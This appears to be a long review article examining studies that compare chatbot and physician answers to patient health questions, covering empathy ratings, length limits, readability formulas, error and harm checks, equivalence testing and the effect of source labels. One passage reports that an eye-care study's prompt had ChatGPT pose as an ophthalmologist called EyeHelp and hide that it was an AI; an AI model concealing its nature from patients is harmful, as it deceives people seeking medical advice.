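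Jessica Kelley, a nurse practitioner who was one of the raters, called the chatbot's information "nuanced and accurate" in the UC San Diego press release *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. She also said it often addressed more aspects of the question, and the published examples support this. In reply to a question about bleach in the eye, the physician said to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control, while the chatbot explained how to rinse it, for how long, and which symptoms needed urgent attention. But the researchers did not measure completeness, so it is unclear how often the chatbot covered more across the 195 questions.

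### What the empathy scores measured

Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) argued in *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, that the physicians on Reddit had used the ordinary style of a social network, while ChatGPT had used its standard conversational style. They suggested that the comparison would have been fairer if ChatGPT had been told to reply like a Reddit user. The journal printed their letter with another by Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023) and a reply from Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023).

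Whether this objection succeeds depends on the purpose of the comparison. A brief public comment by an unpaid volunteer is poor evidence of whether doctors are less empathetic than ChatGPT, because the same doctor might be much warmer with a patient in the room. The objection is weaker if the purpose is to find out which answer would suit the person who posted the question, since that person actually received the brief comment and changing the chatbot's style would make the test less realistic.

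The empathy scale is another weak point, because raters gave a single score for "empathy or bedside manner" on a question the researchers had not tested in advance. Raters had to decide for themselves whether empathy meant sympathy, politeness or attention to the patient's worries. The researchers conceded that raters could also have mistaken length for empathy. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, contrast single questions that researchers devise themselves with established questionnaires, such as the ten-item Consultation and Relational Empathy measure.

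Vannacci and colleagues also objected that a chatbot can imitate empathy without feeling anything. In *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, Kreitmair (2025) develops this into a broader argument that patients are entitled to expect a clinician to recognize them as a person whose reasons matter, and that a chatbot can only produce the words that usually go with such recognition. This counts against the headline that ChatGPT has more empathy than doctors, but it doesn't contradict the ratings, which record how empathetic a text seemed to a reader.

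### From the forum to a doctor's inbox

No patients took part in the rating, and the researchers noted that patients might judge empathy differently or dislike getting an answer from an AI. The review *Large Language Models and Empathy* wrongly states that patients preferred the chatbot's responses in 78.6% of cases; those preferences came from five clinicians. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* later found that online participants also rated the chatbot's answers higher, but these participants had not asked the questions themselves.

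Ayers and colleagues named the forum as the main limitation. A patient's own doctor may know their history and have their records, while the physicians on Reddit and the chatbot had only the post. The sample also did not represent the many messages to doctors about appointments, prescription refills or test results. Howcroft and colleagues add that health forums on Reddit often attract people who are desperate or can't get timely care, so the questions may differ from those in an ordinary clinic.

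The researchers suggested that ChatGPT write drafts for doctors or support staff to edit, rather than answer patients by itself, and called for randomized trials to measure the effect on patients and on doctors' workloads. Whether drafting saves time depends largely on how many errors the doctor has to find. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of questions about drug treatment, did check the answers for errors, and its evaluators found wrong information in ChatGPT's answers three to eight times as often as in physicians'. Its researchers warned that searching a draft for such errors could sometimes take longer than writing the reply from scratch. That study's questions came from health professionals and were more complex than most r/AskDocs posts, so GPT-3.5's error rate on the 195 Reddit questions may have been lower.

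## Cancer and eye-care questions judged by specialists

Ayers and colleagues' raters did not score accuracy separately, and ChatGPT's answers were four times as long as the physicians'. Two other studies addressed these problems. In one, researchers limited the length of chatbots' answers to cancer questions, and specialists scored accuracy, completeness and empathy separately. In the other, ophthalmologists checked answers to eye-care questions for errors and possible harm. The chatbots are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the study designs are still useful.

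### Cancer questions with separate scores

In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (2024), Chen, Parsa and colleagues took a random sample of 200 cancer questions posted on r/AskDocs between January 2018 and May 2023, each with a verified physician's reply. They gave every question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and told the chatbots to keep their answers to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies.

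Six specialists rated the answers blind: two in radiation oncology, two in medical oncology and two in palliative care. Each answer was scored by three of them, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). All six were coauthors of the paper, so, like Ayers and colleagues' raters, they had a stake in the study.

The doctors who wrote the human replies were less specialized than the raters. The paper's abstract attributes the replies to six verified oncologists, but the methods section describes the writers only as verified physicians, and six is the number of raters. Some of the replies may well have come from doctors who don't treat cancer. The researchers noted that a generalist could have answered most of the questions.

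| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Completeness | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Focus | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.57 | 3.56 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Overall empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| Overall readability | 3.07 | 3.42 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| Mean length in words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 10.1 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 10.3 |

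Claude scored higher than the physicians by 0.39 points for accuracy, 0.77 for completeness and 1.19 for empathy. Its advantage was about three times as large for empathy as for accuracy. A single question about which answer was better would not have separated these differences.

A point of accuracy isn't necessarily worth the same as a point of empathy, and the physicians' accuracy scores varied less than their empathy scores. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the physicians' scores, a measure of their spread, is one way to allow for this. The gaps, estimated from the published confidence intervals, are then roughly 0.7 standard deviations for accuracy, 1.0 for completeness and 1.6 for empathy. The order is the same, but the empathy gap is now only a little over twice the accuracy gap.

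GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 points above the physicians for accuracy, the only chatbot advantage in the specialists' ratings that was not statistically significant. Its leads for completeness (0.32) and empathy (0.74) were significant. Its overall quality score was also significantly higher, but that does not mean the specialists found its medical facts clearly better.

Chen and colleagues also divided empathy into two parts. In an interview with The Hospitalist, David Chen said that cognitive empathy means understanding a patient's thoughts and feelings and adapting the advice to them, for example when a patient values quality of life over the most effective treatment. Emotional empathy is supportive language, such as "I can see how that makes you feel". All three chatbots had a larger lead for emotional empathy than for cognitive empathy, with Claude leading by 1.27 and 1.03 respectively. The chatbots'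 leads for cognitive empathy suggest that the specialists saw more in the answers than stock supportive phrases.

### What the word limit controlled

Chen told the interviewer that because of the word limit, verbosity "was no longer a significant factor". This is doubtful for Claude, whose answers averaged 198 words, and the paper lists the overrun as a possible confounder. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came much closer to the limit, and the specialists still scored both above the physicians for overall quality and empathy. GPT-4's answers averaged only 15 words more than the physicians' and scored 0.41 points higher for accuracy, 0.64 for completeness and 0.85 for empathy.

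Claude's answers were 58 words longer than GPT-4's on average. They scored 0.13 points higher for completeness and 0.34 higher for empathy, but no higher for accuracy. The extra length could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the models. Claude's score for focus was almost the same as GPT-4's, so the extra words apparently didn't seem like much of a digression.

The limit probably reduced the chatbots' advantage. Ayers and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 without a limit and found gaps of 0.87 for quality and 1.50 for empathy, compared with 0.25 and 0.74 in the cancer study. But the questions, raters and wording of the scales also differed, and the physicians' replies in the cancer study were more than twice as long as those in the Ayers study.

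Limiting a chatbot's answers to the physicians' average length doesn't match the lengths on each question. Suppose three physicians each answer a different question, in 20, 45 and 310 words. Their average is 125, so a chatbot that writes to the limit uses 125 words each time. Its answers are much longer than the physicians' on the first two questions and much shorter on the third. If going from 20 words to 125 improves an answer more than going from 125 to 310, the chatbot will get the higher average score even though the average lengths are equal.

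The real replies seem to have been about this uneven in length. For a follow-up study, *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) selected 100 of the same questions. The physicians' replies averaged 100 words, and the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of nearly 130. Since no reply can have fewer than zero words, a few very long ones must have raised the average, and most were probably shorter than 100 words. By the same calculation, GPT-4's answers in the 2024 study were typically within about ten words of their average.

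This matters because longer physician replies tended to score higher for both quality and empathy. Researchers could match length more closely by limiting each chatbot answer to the length of the physician's reply to the same question. Some answers would then be only a sentence or two long, which few chatbot users would ask for. Researchers could instead compare only pairs of similar length, but this would leave out most of the hurried replies, which people on the forum also receive.

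Chatbots also don't reliably keep to length limits. In the follow-up, the researchers asked for 100 words, and the original version of Claude averaged 192. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, a study of questions from a Brazilian YouTube channel, the prompt asked for brevity, but Google's Gemini wrote much longer answers than the other chatbots and the specialists. Studies should therefore report the length of the answers as well as the instruction.

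Specialists don't always prefer the longer answer. Bondok, Selvakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Ophthalmologist and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, set no length limit, and GPT-4o's answers to eye-care questions averaged 338 words, compared with 81 for the ophthalmologists' answers. Two ophthalmologists who rated answers to 100 of the questions preferred the chatbot's in 49.5% of cases and rated the two sources about equally for empathy. They thought some of the more detailed answers read too much like a textbook to suit patients.

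### Readability ratings and grade-level formulas

Chen and colleagues measured readability in two ways and got conflicting results. The specialists rated the physicians' replies the least readable of the four sets of answers. But the physicians' replies had the lowest Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which should mean they were the easiest to read. The difference in grade level between their replies and Claude's was not significant.

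The formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to understand a text. Researchers developed it for the US Navy, and it uses only the average length of sentences and words. *AI Chatbots in Pediatric Orthopedics*, a study of chatbot answers to parents' questions about bowlegs and knock knees, gives it as:

grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

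An answer with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 7.96, or about eighth grade. With 20 words per sentence, it scores 9.91, even if its words are just as familiar.

The formula doesn't account for meaning. "The mets are in the node" has six words of one syllable each and gets a grade level below zero, but many patients won't know that "mets" are metastases, tumors that have spread from elsewhere. Explaining the word would lengthen the sentence and raise its grade level. Spelling mistakes, missing punctuation and poor organization can also make a reply hard to follow without making its words longer. Chen and colleagues suggested that the physicians' informal tone and uneven grammar and spelling might explain the conflict.

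Grade-level formulas also agree poorly with readers in other settings. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation was 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.37 for the best formula, where 1 is perfect agreement. Readers gave one summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, but most of the formulas placed it at college level or above. It used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained it as "a very serious lung disease".

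Readability ratings from language models did better, with correlations of up to 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found across five datasets that model-based measures matched people's judgments more closely than formulas did, though still far from perfectly.

The specialists' ratings have a different weakness. An oncologist can tell whether an answer is well organized but may not notice which terms would confuse a patient. To find out whether patients understood an answer, researchers would have to ask them to explain it in their own words or say what they would do next.

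### Eye-care answers checked for error and harm

Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) focused on accuracy in *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*. They used the Eye Care Forum, where ophthalmologists affiliated with the American Academy of Ophthalmology answered the public's questions. They started with 4,747 answered questions, removed those that mentioned outdated treatments, included photographs or contained identifying details, and drew 200 of the rest at random. The human baseline was the first ophthalmologist's answer to each question.

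All 200 answers came from only nine ophthalmologists, so the baseline depends heavily on the habits of a few people. They had been board certified for a median of about 31 years. Their answers dated from 2007 to 2016, but the raters judged them in 2023, so advice that was sound when a doctor gave it may have looked wrong. Because the posts were old, they may also have been in the chatbot's training data, as the researchers acknowledged.

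The supplement to *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and ChatGPT Responses to Online Patient Eye Care Questions* (2023) gives the full prompt. It instructed ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to play an ophthalmologist called EyeHelp, hide that it was an AI, write with empathy and use fewer than six sentences. It also instructed ChatGPT to refer patients to their own ophthalmologist whenever it was not highly confident, which probably made harmful advice less likely. ChatGPT did not always keep to the sentence limit, and one answer to a person with six numbered questions ran to about 15 sentences. The median answer was 129 words for ChatGPT and 77.5 for the ophthalmologists.

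Eight ophthalmologists, all coauthors, read the 200 questions, each with either the human or the chatbot answer. Four of them saw one set of answers, and the other four saw the alternate answer to each question, so each source received 800 ratings. No rater saw both answers to a question, so the study contains no pairwise preferences. The raters recorded whether an answer contained incorrect or inappropriate material, how likely it was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be, and how the answer related to medical consensus.

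| Share of ratings that recorded | ChatGPT | Ophthalmologists | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or inappropriate material | 22.6% | 24.6% | 0.92 (0.77–1.10) |
| Such material with great clinical significance | 4.6% | 5.5% | 0.84 (0.55–1.29)* |
| Potential or definite harm | 13.5% | 16.0% | 0.84 (0.67–1.07) |
| Some extent of possible harm | 17.6% | 17.9% | 0.99 (0.80–1.22) |
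| Possible severe or vision-threatening harm | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.85 (0.49–1.47)* |
| Opposition to medical consensus | 6.1% | 7.8% | 0.79 (0.55–1.13)* |

\* Calculated from the published counts.

None of these differences was statistically significant. The consensus ratings are hard to interpret because the raters said that no widely accepted consensus existed in almost two thirds of cases for both sources. Some raters may have chosen that option when they saw nothing to object to.

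The raters needed specialist knowledge to recognize the errors. A woman asked about two tests her husband was about to have, including "a Goldman's Test". The ophthalmologist correctly described a manual test of the field of vision and said the pupils would not need dilating. The chatbot described a different test named after Goldmann, which measures pressure inside the eye, and said it typically involved drops to dilate the pupils.

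The figure of about 24% for "incorrect or inappropriate" material in the human answers includes faults other than factual errors. For example, when someone without insurance asked how to find low-cost cataract surgery, the ophthalmologist suggested contacting services for blind people. The comment on this answer called it relatively unhelpful, since surgery could treat the vision loss.

### Whether the ophthalmologists could spot the chatbot

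The raters also guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer. According to the paper, they were right 61.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Individual raters' accuracy ranged from 45% to 74%.

The paper's detailed counts don't match its published accuracy of 61.3%. As printed, they give an accuracy of 57.2% and imply that the raters attributed 79% of the chatbot's answers and 65% of the ophthalmologists' answers to an AI. That makes the chatbot's answers 1.22 times as likely as the ophthalmologists' to be labeled AI, but the paper reports a ratio of 1.72. Swapping the labels "definitely written by a human" and "definitely written by AI" reproduces both published figures, so the labels were probably reversed in the table. If so, the raters attributed 54% of the chatbot's answers and 32% of the ophthalmologists' answers to an AI, and the paper is wrong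 to say that they labeled 40% of human answers as definitely AI-written.

With either set of figures, the blinding worked better than in many comparisons. The chatbot had instructions to pass as a human, and the raters could not compare the two answers side by side for length or polish. Because of this blinding, the raters' opinions about AI are less likely to have influenced their ratings of error and harm.

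### Why finding no difference is not equivalence

Bernstein and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT and ophthalmologists "may provide comparable quality" of advice. This does not prove that their answers were equally safe. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. The data can be unsurprising because the difference is tiny or because the sample is too small to reveal a large one. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, gives two invented comparisons of heart rates with the same p-value, 0.245, but only one rules out a difference large enough to matter.

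To show equivalence, researchers first choose limits within which a difference is too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that, under the usual procedure, the two sides count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those limits. In tests of whether the body absorbs two versions of a drug similarly, for example, the limits for the ratio between them are 0.80 and 1.25.

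Bernstein and colleagues set no such limits. If the limits for drugs are borrowed to illustrate the method, the published counts give these 90% intervals:

- Incorrect or inappropriate material: 0.79 to 1.07. This narrowly misses equivalence, but only because the chatbot may have had noticeably fewer errors. An increase of 25% or more is ruled out.
- Severe or vision-threatening harm: 0.54 to 1.35. The chatbot's rate could be about half the ophthalmologists' or a third higher.

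The study is therefore fairly informative about errors in general, but much less about the rare answers that might cause someone to lose their sight. Raters mentioned severe harm in only 50 of the 1,600 ratings. An increase of 25% in an outcome this serious might also be far too large to dismiss.

These intervals are probably too narrow, as in Ayers and colleagues' study, because several raters judged each answer. With the same assumed correlation of 0.5, the published 95% interval for incorrect material widens from 0.77–1.10 to about 0.70–1.21.

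Chen and colleagues called their cancer study an "equivalence trial", but they did not state how small a difference would count as equivalent, and they tested only for differences. Their non-significant result for accuracy therefore does not show that GPT-3.5 and the physicians were equally accurate. The confidence intervals for the two scores just touch, at 3.23, so a small real advantage for GPT-3.5 is quite possible. Bondok and colleagues made the opposite mistake. Their abstract concludes that the raters gave the chatbot higher accuracy, but the difference between its score of 5.8 out of 7 and the ophthalmologists' 5.5 was not significant (p = 0.07).

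### What specialists and accuracy scores add

Claude's lead was smallest for accuracy, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to send a chatbot's draft because a wrong fact is harder to notice than a warm tone. Bondok and colleagues reported that their raters sometimes preferred the less accurate answer because it was clearer and suited patients better, so a specialist's preference for an answer doesn't necessarily mean the same specialist found it more accurate.

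Separate scores can still influence one another, as they may have in Ayers and colleagues' study. None of these teams described having raters check claims against a guideline or textbook. Chen and colleagues also did not match questions to raters' subspecialties, so a palliative care doctor might have judged advice about radiation doses.

An average accuracy score can also hide dangerous answers. Suppose one chatbot scores 4 on 90 of 100 answers and 1 on the other ten, while another scores 3 on half its answers and 4 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 3.7 against 3.5, but a patient who receives one of its ten bad answers could come to serious harm. Counting serious errors, as the ophthalmologists did, reveals this risk. Because such errors are rare, measuring their frequency well takes far more than 200 questions.

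## The same answers under different raters and labels

All the raters in the cancer and eye-care studies were specialists, and nobody told them who had written each answer. Most patients have no medical training, and they often know whether they are reading a doctor's reply or a chatbot's. Either difference could lead patients to prefer different answers than the specialists did.

### Separating the text from the label

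In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall reused a random 65 of the r/AskDocs questions from Ayers and colleagues' 2023 study, along with the original answers. They varied the true author and the source label independently, so some participants read a physician's reply labeled as a physician's, and others read the same reply labeled as a chatbot's. The 1,454 US adults in the final sample each read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5.

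| Rating | Chatbot text, chatbot label | Chatbot text, physician label | Physician text, chatbot label | Physician text, physician label | Effect of text | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Quality | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 3.12 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Each effect in the last two columns is the average of two differences. For empathy, the chatbot's text scored 3.30 − 2.33 = 0.97 points higher than the physicians' when both had a chatbot label and 3.65 − 2.58 = 1.07 points higher when both had a physician label, for an average of 1.02. The physician label added 3.65 − 3.30 = 0.35 points to the chatbot's text and 2.58 − 2.33 = 0.25 points to the physicians', for an average of 0.30. The label's effect was largest for trust and smallest for quality.

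With honest labels, the chatbot still led by 0.72 points for empathy (3.30 against 2.58), so telling readers the truth would reduce its advantage but not remove it. The paper's separate test of whether it replicated the 2023 result gives means of 3.25 and 2.60, close to those of the two honestly labeled groups. This test probably used only the honest labels, because pooling readers under both labels could not have produced either mean.

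The paper calls the effects of both text and label large. But its statistics imply that the researchers analyzed average ratings for about 60 questions rather than the 1,454 individual ratings. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between readers, which makes any consistent effect look larger. The label probably affects one person's opinion of a single answer less than "large" suggests.

### Why the physicians seemed less caring

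Eleven research assistants, who did not know that any of the answers came from a chatbot, coded 13 features of the texts on a three-point scale, where 1 meant the feature was absent. The biggest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11.

ChatGPT also scored much higher for paying attention to the particular person (2.41 against 1.56) and for collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42). Its lead for reassurance was smaller (1.75 against 1.46). The physicians were slightly more directive and used the same amount of medical jargon as ChatGPT. They may therefore have scored low on empathy more because they seemed to have little time for the asker than because they offered less reassurance.

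That impression may have come largely from length, since the physicians' replies were much shorter than ChatGPT's and a coder can easily read a short reply as rushed. The researchers did not compare texts of equal length.

### Missing replies and missing readers

Ruben and colleagues left out 12 of the original 195 replies because they asked for more information, which implied that the conversation had continued. A random sample of 65 would have included about four of them, so keeping them would hardly have changed the averages. But asking how long a fever has lasted, or what drugs someone takes, is often the most useful thing a doctor can do. Because the study compares only finished answers, it can't show whether doctors or chatbots are better at noticing that a question lacks an important detail.

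The loss of participants is a more serious problem. The researchers recruited 2,484 people but kept only those who passed an attention check, summarized the patient's question accurately and correctly recalled who had supposedly written the answer. This removed 41% of participants and left 1,454. The final groups were very uneven, with 476 people who had seen the chatbot label and 978 who had seen the physician label.

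The paper does not give the starting size of each group. If the researchers assigned equal numbers, 1,242 people began with each label, and 79% of those told "physician" remained but only 38% of those told "chatbot". The people who remembered the chatbot label might then have been unusually interested in or suspicious of AI. The researchers may instead have assigned more people to the physician label, which would be harmless.

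This uncertainty affects the estimate for the label much more than the one for the text. Among people who saw the chatbot label, 246 had read the chatbot's text and 230 a physician's. Among those who saw the physician label, 475 had read the chatbot's text and 503 a physician's. The losses therefore don't seem to have depended much on which text people read.

### Label effects in other experiments

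Other researchers have found label effects of a similar size with fewer lost participants. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and said it came from a physician, an AI or a physician working with an AI. In the first of two experiments, readers rated the advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic and 0.28 more reliable under the physician label than under the AI label. The label did not affect how easy the advice seemed to understand. The second experiment had similar results, and only 9.4% of its participants failed to recall the label.

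Readers rated advice labeled as coming from "a physician with AI" no higher than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. If chatbots draft replies for doctors to edit, as has been proposed, telling patients about the chatbot's part might lose as much goodwill as sending its answer unedited. Readers also said they were less willing to follow advice when the label mentioned AI, but they were about as likely to save a link to the supposed AI service (18.5%) as to the physician service (19.3%).

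A label may need to be conspicuous to have an effect. In the first experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), labels had no significant effect on ratings of advice about a possible breakup, but 31% of participants could not recall what the researchers had told them about the author. In a second experiment, the researchers put the label on every page with an icon of a person or a robot, and the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. The true author still had a larger effect, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and people's advice 3.46.

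Doctors may react to labels too. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians judged answers by AI and by doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Six physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness, but three who knew it rated the AI's answers lower on both. The two groups were made up of different physicians, so the three might have rated the AI's answers lower even without the labels.

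Raters can also form a belief about who wrote an answer when it has no label. The licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) were no better than chance at telling AI psychological advice from expert advice, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. That belief might have raised their ratings, or they might have guessed "expert" because they thought the advice was good.

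In all these experiments, the researchers decided which answer each person read. When people can choose, they often avoid the AI's answer, as Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their first study, 152 people imagined 20 distressing situations and, for each one, chose a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "human" and "AI". They chose the human deck more often, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose those. A label that lowers ratings by a fraction of a point may therefore still put many people off reading the answer.

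### Doctors and patients with bowel disease

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, had three specialists and three patients compare the same pairs of answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Each pair had one human answer and one from GPT-3.5, and the raters were not told which was which. The human answers came from a Chinese question-and-answer book rather than a forum. Eight senior specialists edited the book, and 55 other practitioners and five experienced patients contributed to it.

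The six raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of 1,578 judgements, which is not significantly different from half. Both groups rated its answers as more complete than the book's, with overall averages of 4.21 and 3.88.

The patients rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate than the book's, while the doctors rated the book's as more accurate. The doctors' result is weaker (p = 0.02). The researchers dismissed a similar result for empathy (p = 0.03) because they had run many tests, and the same caution should apply here. Still, the patients clearly did not share the doctors' view, and the researchers suggested that the patients lacked the knowledge to recognize ChatGPT's errors.

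The groups also differed on empathy, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to its text, the patients found the book's answers more empathetic and the doctors saw no difference. But the average over all six raters, three from each group, was higher for ChatGPT (4.06) than for the book (3.99). That would be very unlikely if the patients had favored the book and the doctors had been neutral. The patients probably found ChatGPT more empathetic, the reverse of what the text reports.

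Each group had only three raters, so one unusual rater could produce a difference between doctors and patients. The researchers did not measure inter-rater agreement, but all six raters preferred the same answer on 29 of the 263 questions. Random choices would produce about eight such questions (263 × 2/64), so the raters agreed more than chance but were seldom unanimous. The doctors also appear to have been coauthors, and two of the six raters said toward the end that they could recognize two distinct styles.

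The book did best on 20 questions, mostly about emotional support, that patients had helped to answer. Raters scored these answers significantly higher than ChatGPT's. People who have lived with an illness may know things about coping with it that both chatbots and specialists would leave out.

### What lay raters can and cannot judge

Patients can tell whether an answer is clear, addresses their worry and gets to the point, and they don't automatically favor the longer one. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication* (2025), patients rated ChatGPT's and gastroenterologists' answers about equally overall, but preferred the gastroenterologists' answers about treatment (4.54 versus 4.21) because they were brief and focused.

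*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's answers to 100 patient questions with those of a specialist panel on a public German website. Sixty-four patients and 15 specialists rated the answers, and both groups preferred GPT-4's. The patients gave GPT-4's answers 4.18 for empathy and 4.04 for usefulness, against 2.70 and 2.98 for the panel's. The specialists also rated GPT-4's answers more correct (4.51 against 3.55).

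Three specialists in the relevant field also checked each answer for potentially harmful advice. At least one of them flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers. The specialists rated these 16 lower than the rest for usefulness (3.93 against 4.59) and correctness (3.84 against 4.62), but the patients rated them just as useful and empathetic. Spotting one problem required knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm raise the risk of cancer, which few patients could be expected to know.

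Specialists recorded potential harm in 16.6% of their judgements of the panel's answers, about three times as often as for ChatGPT's. The contrast between specialists and patients is partly a result of the study design, because the same specialists who flagged an answer then marked it down. For 15 of the 16 flagged answers, the other two specialists saw no potential harm.

Shekar and colleagues had four physicians judge 150 of the AI's answers and classed 44% of them as low in accuracy. Laypeople who did not know the source then rated as valid 87% of the low-accuracy answers they read, 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also said they would be about equally likely to follow the advice in all three kinds of answer. Length can't explain these results, since each kind averaged between 40 and 47 words.

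However, an answer was labeled "low accuracy" even if three of the physicians answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate and the fourth answered "yes", so the label did not necessarily mean the answer was wrong. The researchers did not sort the doctors' answers in the same way, so some of those may have been inaccurate too. The result shows that laypeople did not share the physicians' doubts, but it does not show how often they would accept a definite mistake.

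Doctors can miss errors in chatbot answers, just as programmers do in answers about code. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the study of questions about drug treatment, three doctors looked for factual errors in the same GPT-3.5 answers. The doctor with one year of experience found errors in 46% of the answers, the one with four years in 33%, and the one with 23 years in 56%. They often disagreed about which answers were wrong, and more years in practice did not reliably mean finding more errors.

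Specialists can also rate chatbot answers lower than patients do. Ruben and colleagues describe a small study in which 17 rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's and physicians' answers about equally, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower overall and for completeness and readability.

### Two chatbots and a paid consultation service

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, compared answers from physicians, GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot to 239 questions about autism. The questions came from DXY, a Chinese website where patients pay for consultations. Three senior physicians, all coauthors of the paper, read the three answers to each question in random order and without names. They picked the best and scored all three from 1 to 5.

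| | Physicians | GPT-4 | ERNIE Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 46.9% | 34.9% | 18.3% |
| Relevance | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.41 |
| Correctness | 3.66 | 3.73 | 3.52 |
| Usefulness | 3.54 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Empathy | 3.13 | 3.64 | 3.11 |

The gap between GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians on all four scales. For empathy, the two gaps were nearly equal (0.53 and 0.51) because ERNIE Bot scored about the same as the physicians. A test of ERNIE Bot alone would have found no chatbot advantage in empathy. The higher empathy scores in other studies therefore reflect the particular models tested, or how their developers trained them, rather than chatbots in general.

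GPT-4 scored higher than ERNIE Bot on every scale, although the researchers had expected ERNIE Bot to do better because its training included more Chinese text. The physicians did better than both chatbots when patients wanted Chinese books about autism or had described a condition wrongly. This may help explain why the raters found the physicians' answers more useful than GPT-4's but not significantly more correct.

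The physicians' 46.9% is not comparable with results from studies that offer only two answers, because picking at random among three would give each source a third of the choices. The two chatbots also split the other 53.1%, so the published percentages don't show how often raters would have chosen the physicians' answers if GPT-4 had been the only chatbot.

### Physicians by region and experience

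Most raters in the medical studies came from one country, and often from one hospital or research team. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 physicians in several parts of the world. For each of three r/AskDocs questions, the physicians ranked three unlabeled answers, which came from a verified physician, GPT-4 and Meta AI.

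GPT-4 had the best average rank, 1.63, on a scale from 1 (most preferred) to 3 (least preferred). Meta AI averaged 1.83 and the forum physicians 2.53. GPT-4's answer ranked above the forum physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%), almost the same share as in Ayers and colleagues' study. The forum replies came from a pool of recent, highly rated ones, so they may have been better than the first replies that Ayers and colleagues used.

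The researchers reported that human answers ranked last in every region and at every level of experience. The evidence is weak outside a few groups. North America had 25 physicians, Africa 13 and Asia 8, but Europe and the "Americas" category had one each. The paper's abstract and main text give different average ranks for Meta AI in those two regions. The abstract's average of 1.75 for the Americas is impossible for one person ranking answers to three questions, because the average of three whole numbers can't end in .75.

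Experience made little visible difference to the rankings. GPT-4's average rank was 1.58 among the 28 physicians with less than five years in practice and 1.56 among the six with 10 to 15 years. The nine physicians with more than 15 years also ranked the forum physicians' answers last. The researchers did not test for statistical differences between these groups, and they recruited through professional networks with an invitation that mentioned AI. The survey suggests that a preference for chatbot answers is not limited to American or young doctors, but it can't show whether the preference varies by region.

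### Where the human answers came from

The studies used very different human baselines, from quick comments by volunteers to text that several specialists had checked.

| Study | Human answers | Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | First physician reply on r/AskDocs | GPT-3.5 | Raters preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of judgements |
| Brooks and colleagues | Highly rated physician replies on r/AskDocs | GPT-4 | Chatbot ranked higher in 79% of comparisons |
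| Armbruster and colleagues | Specialist panel on a public German website | GPT-4 | Chatbot scored higher on every scale |
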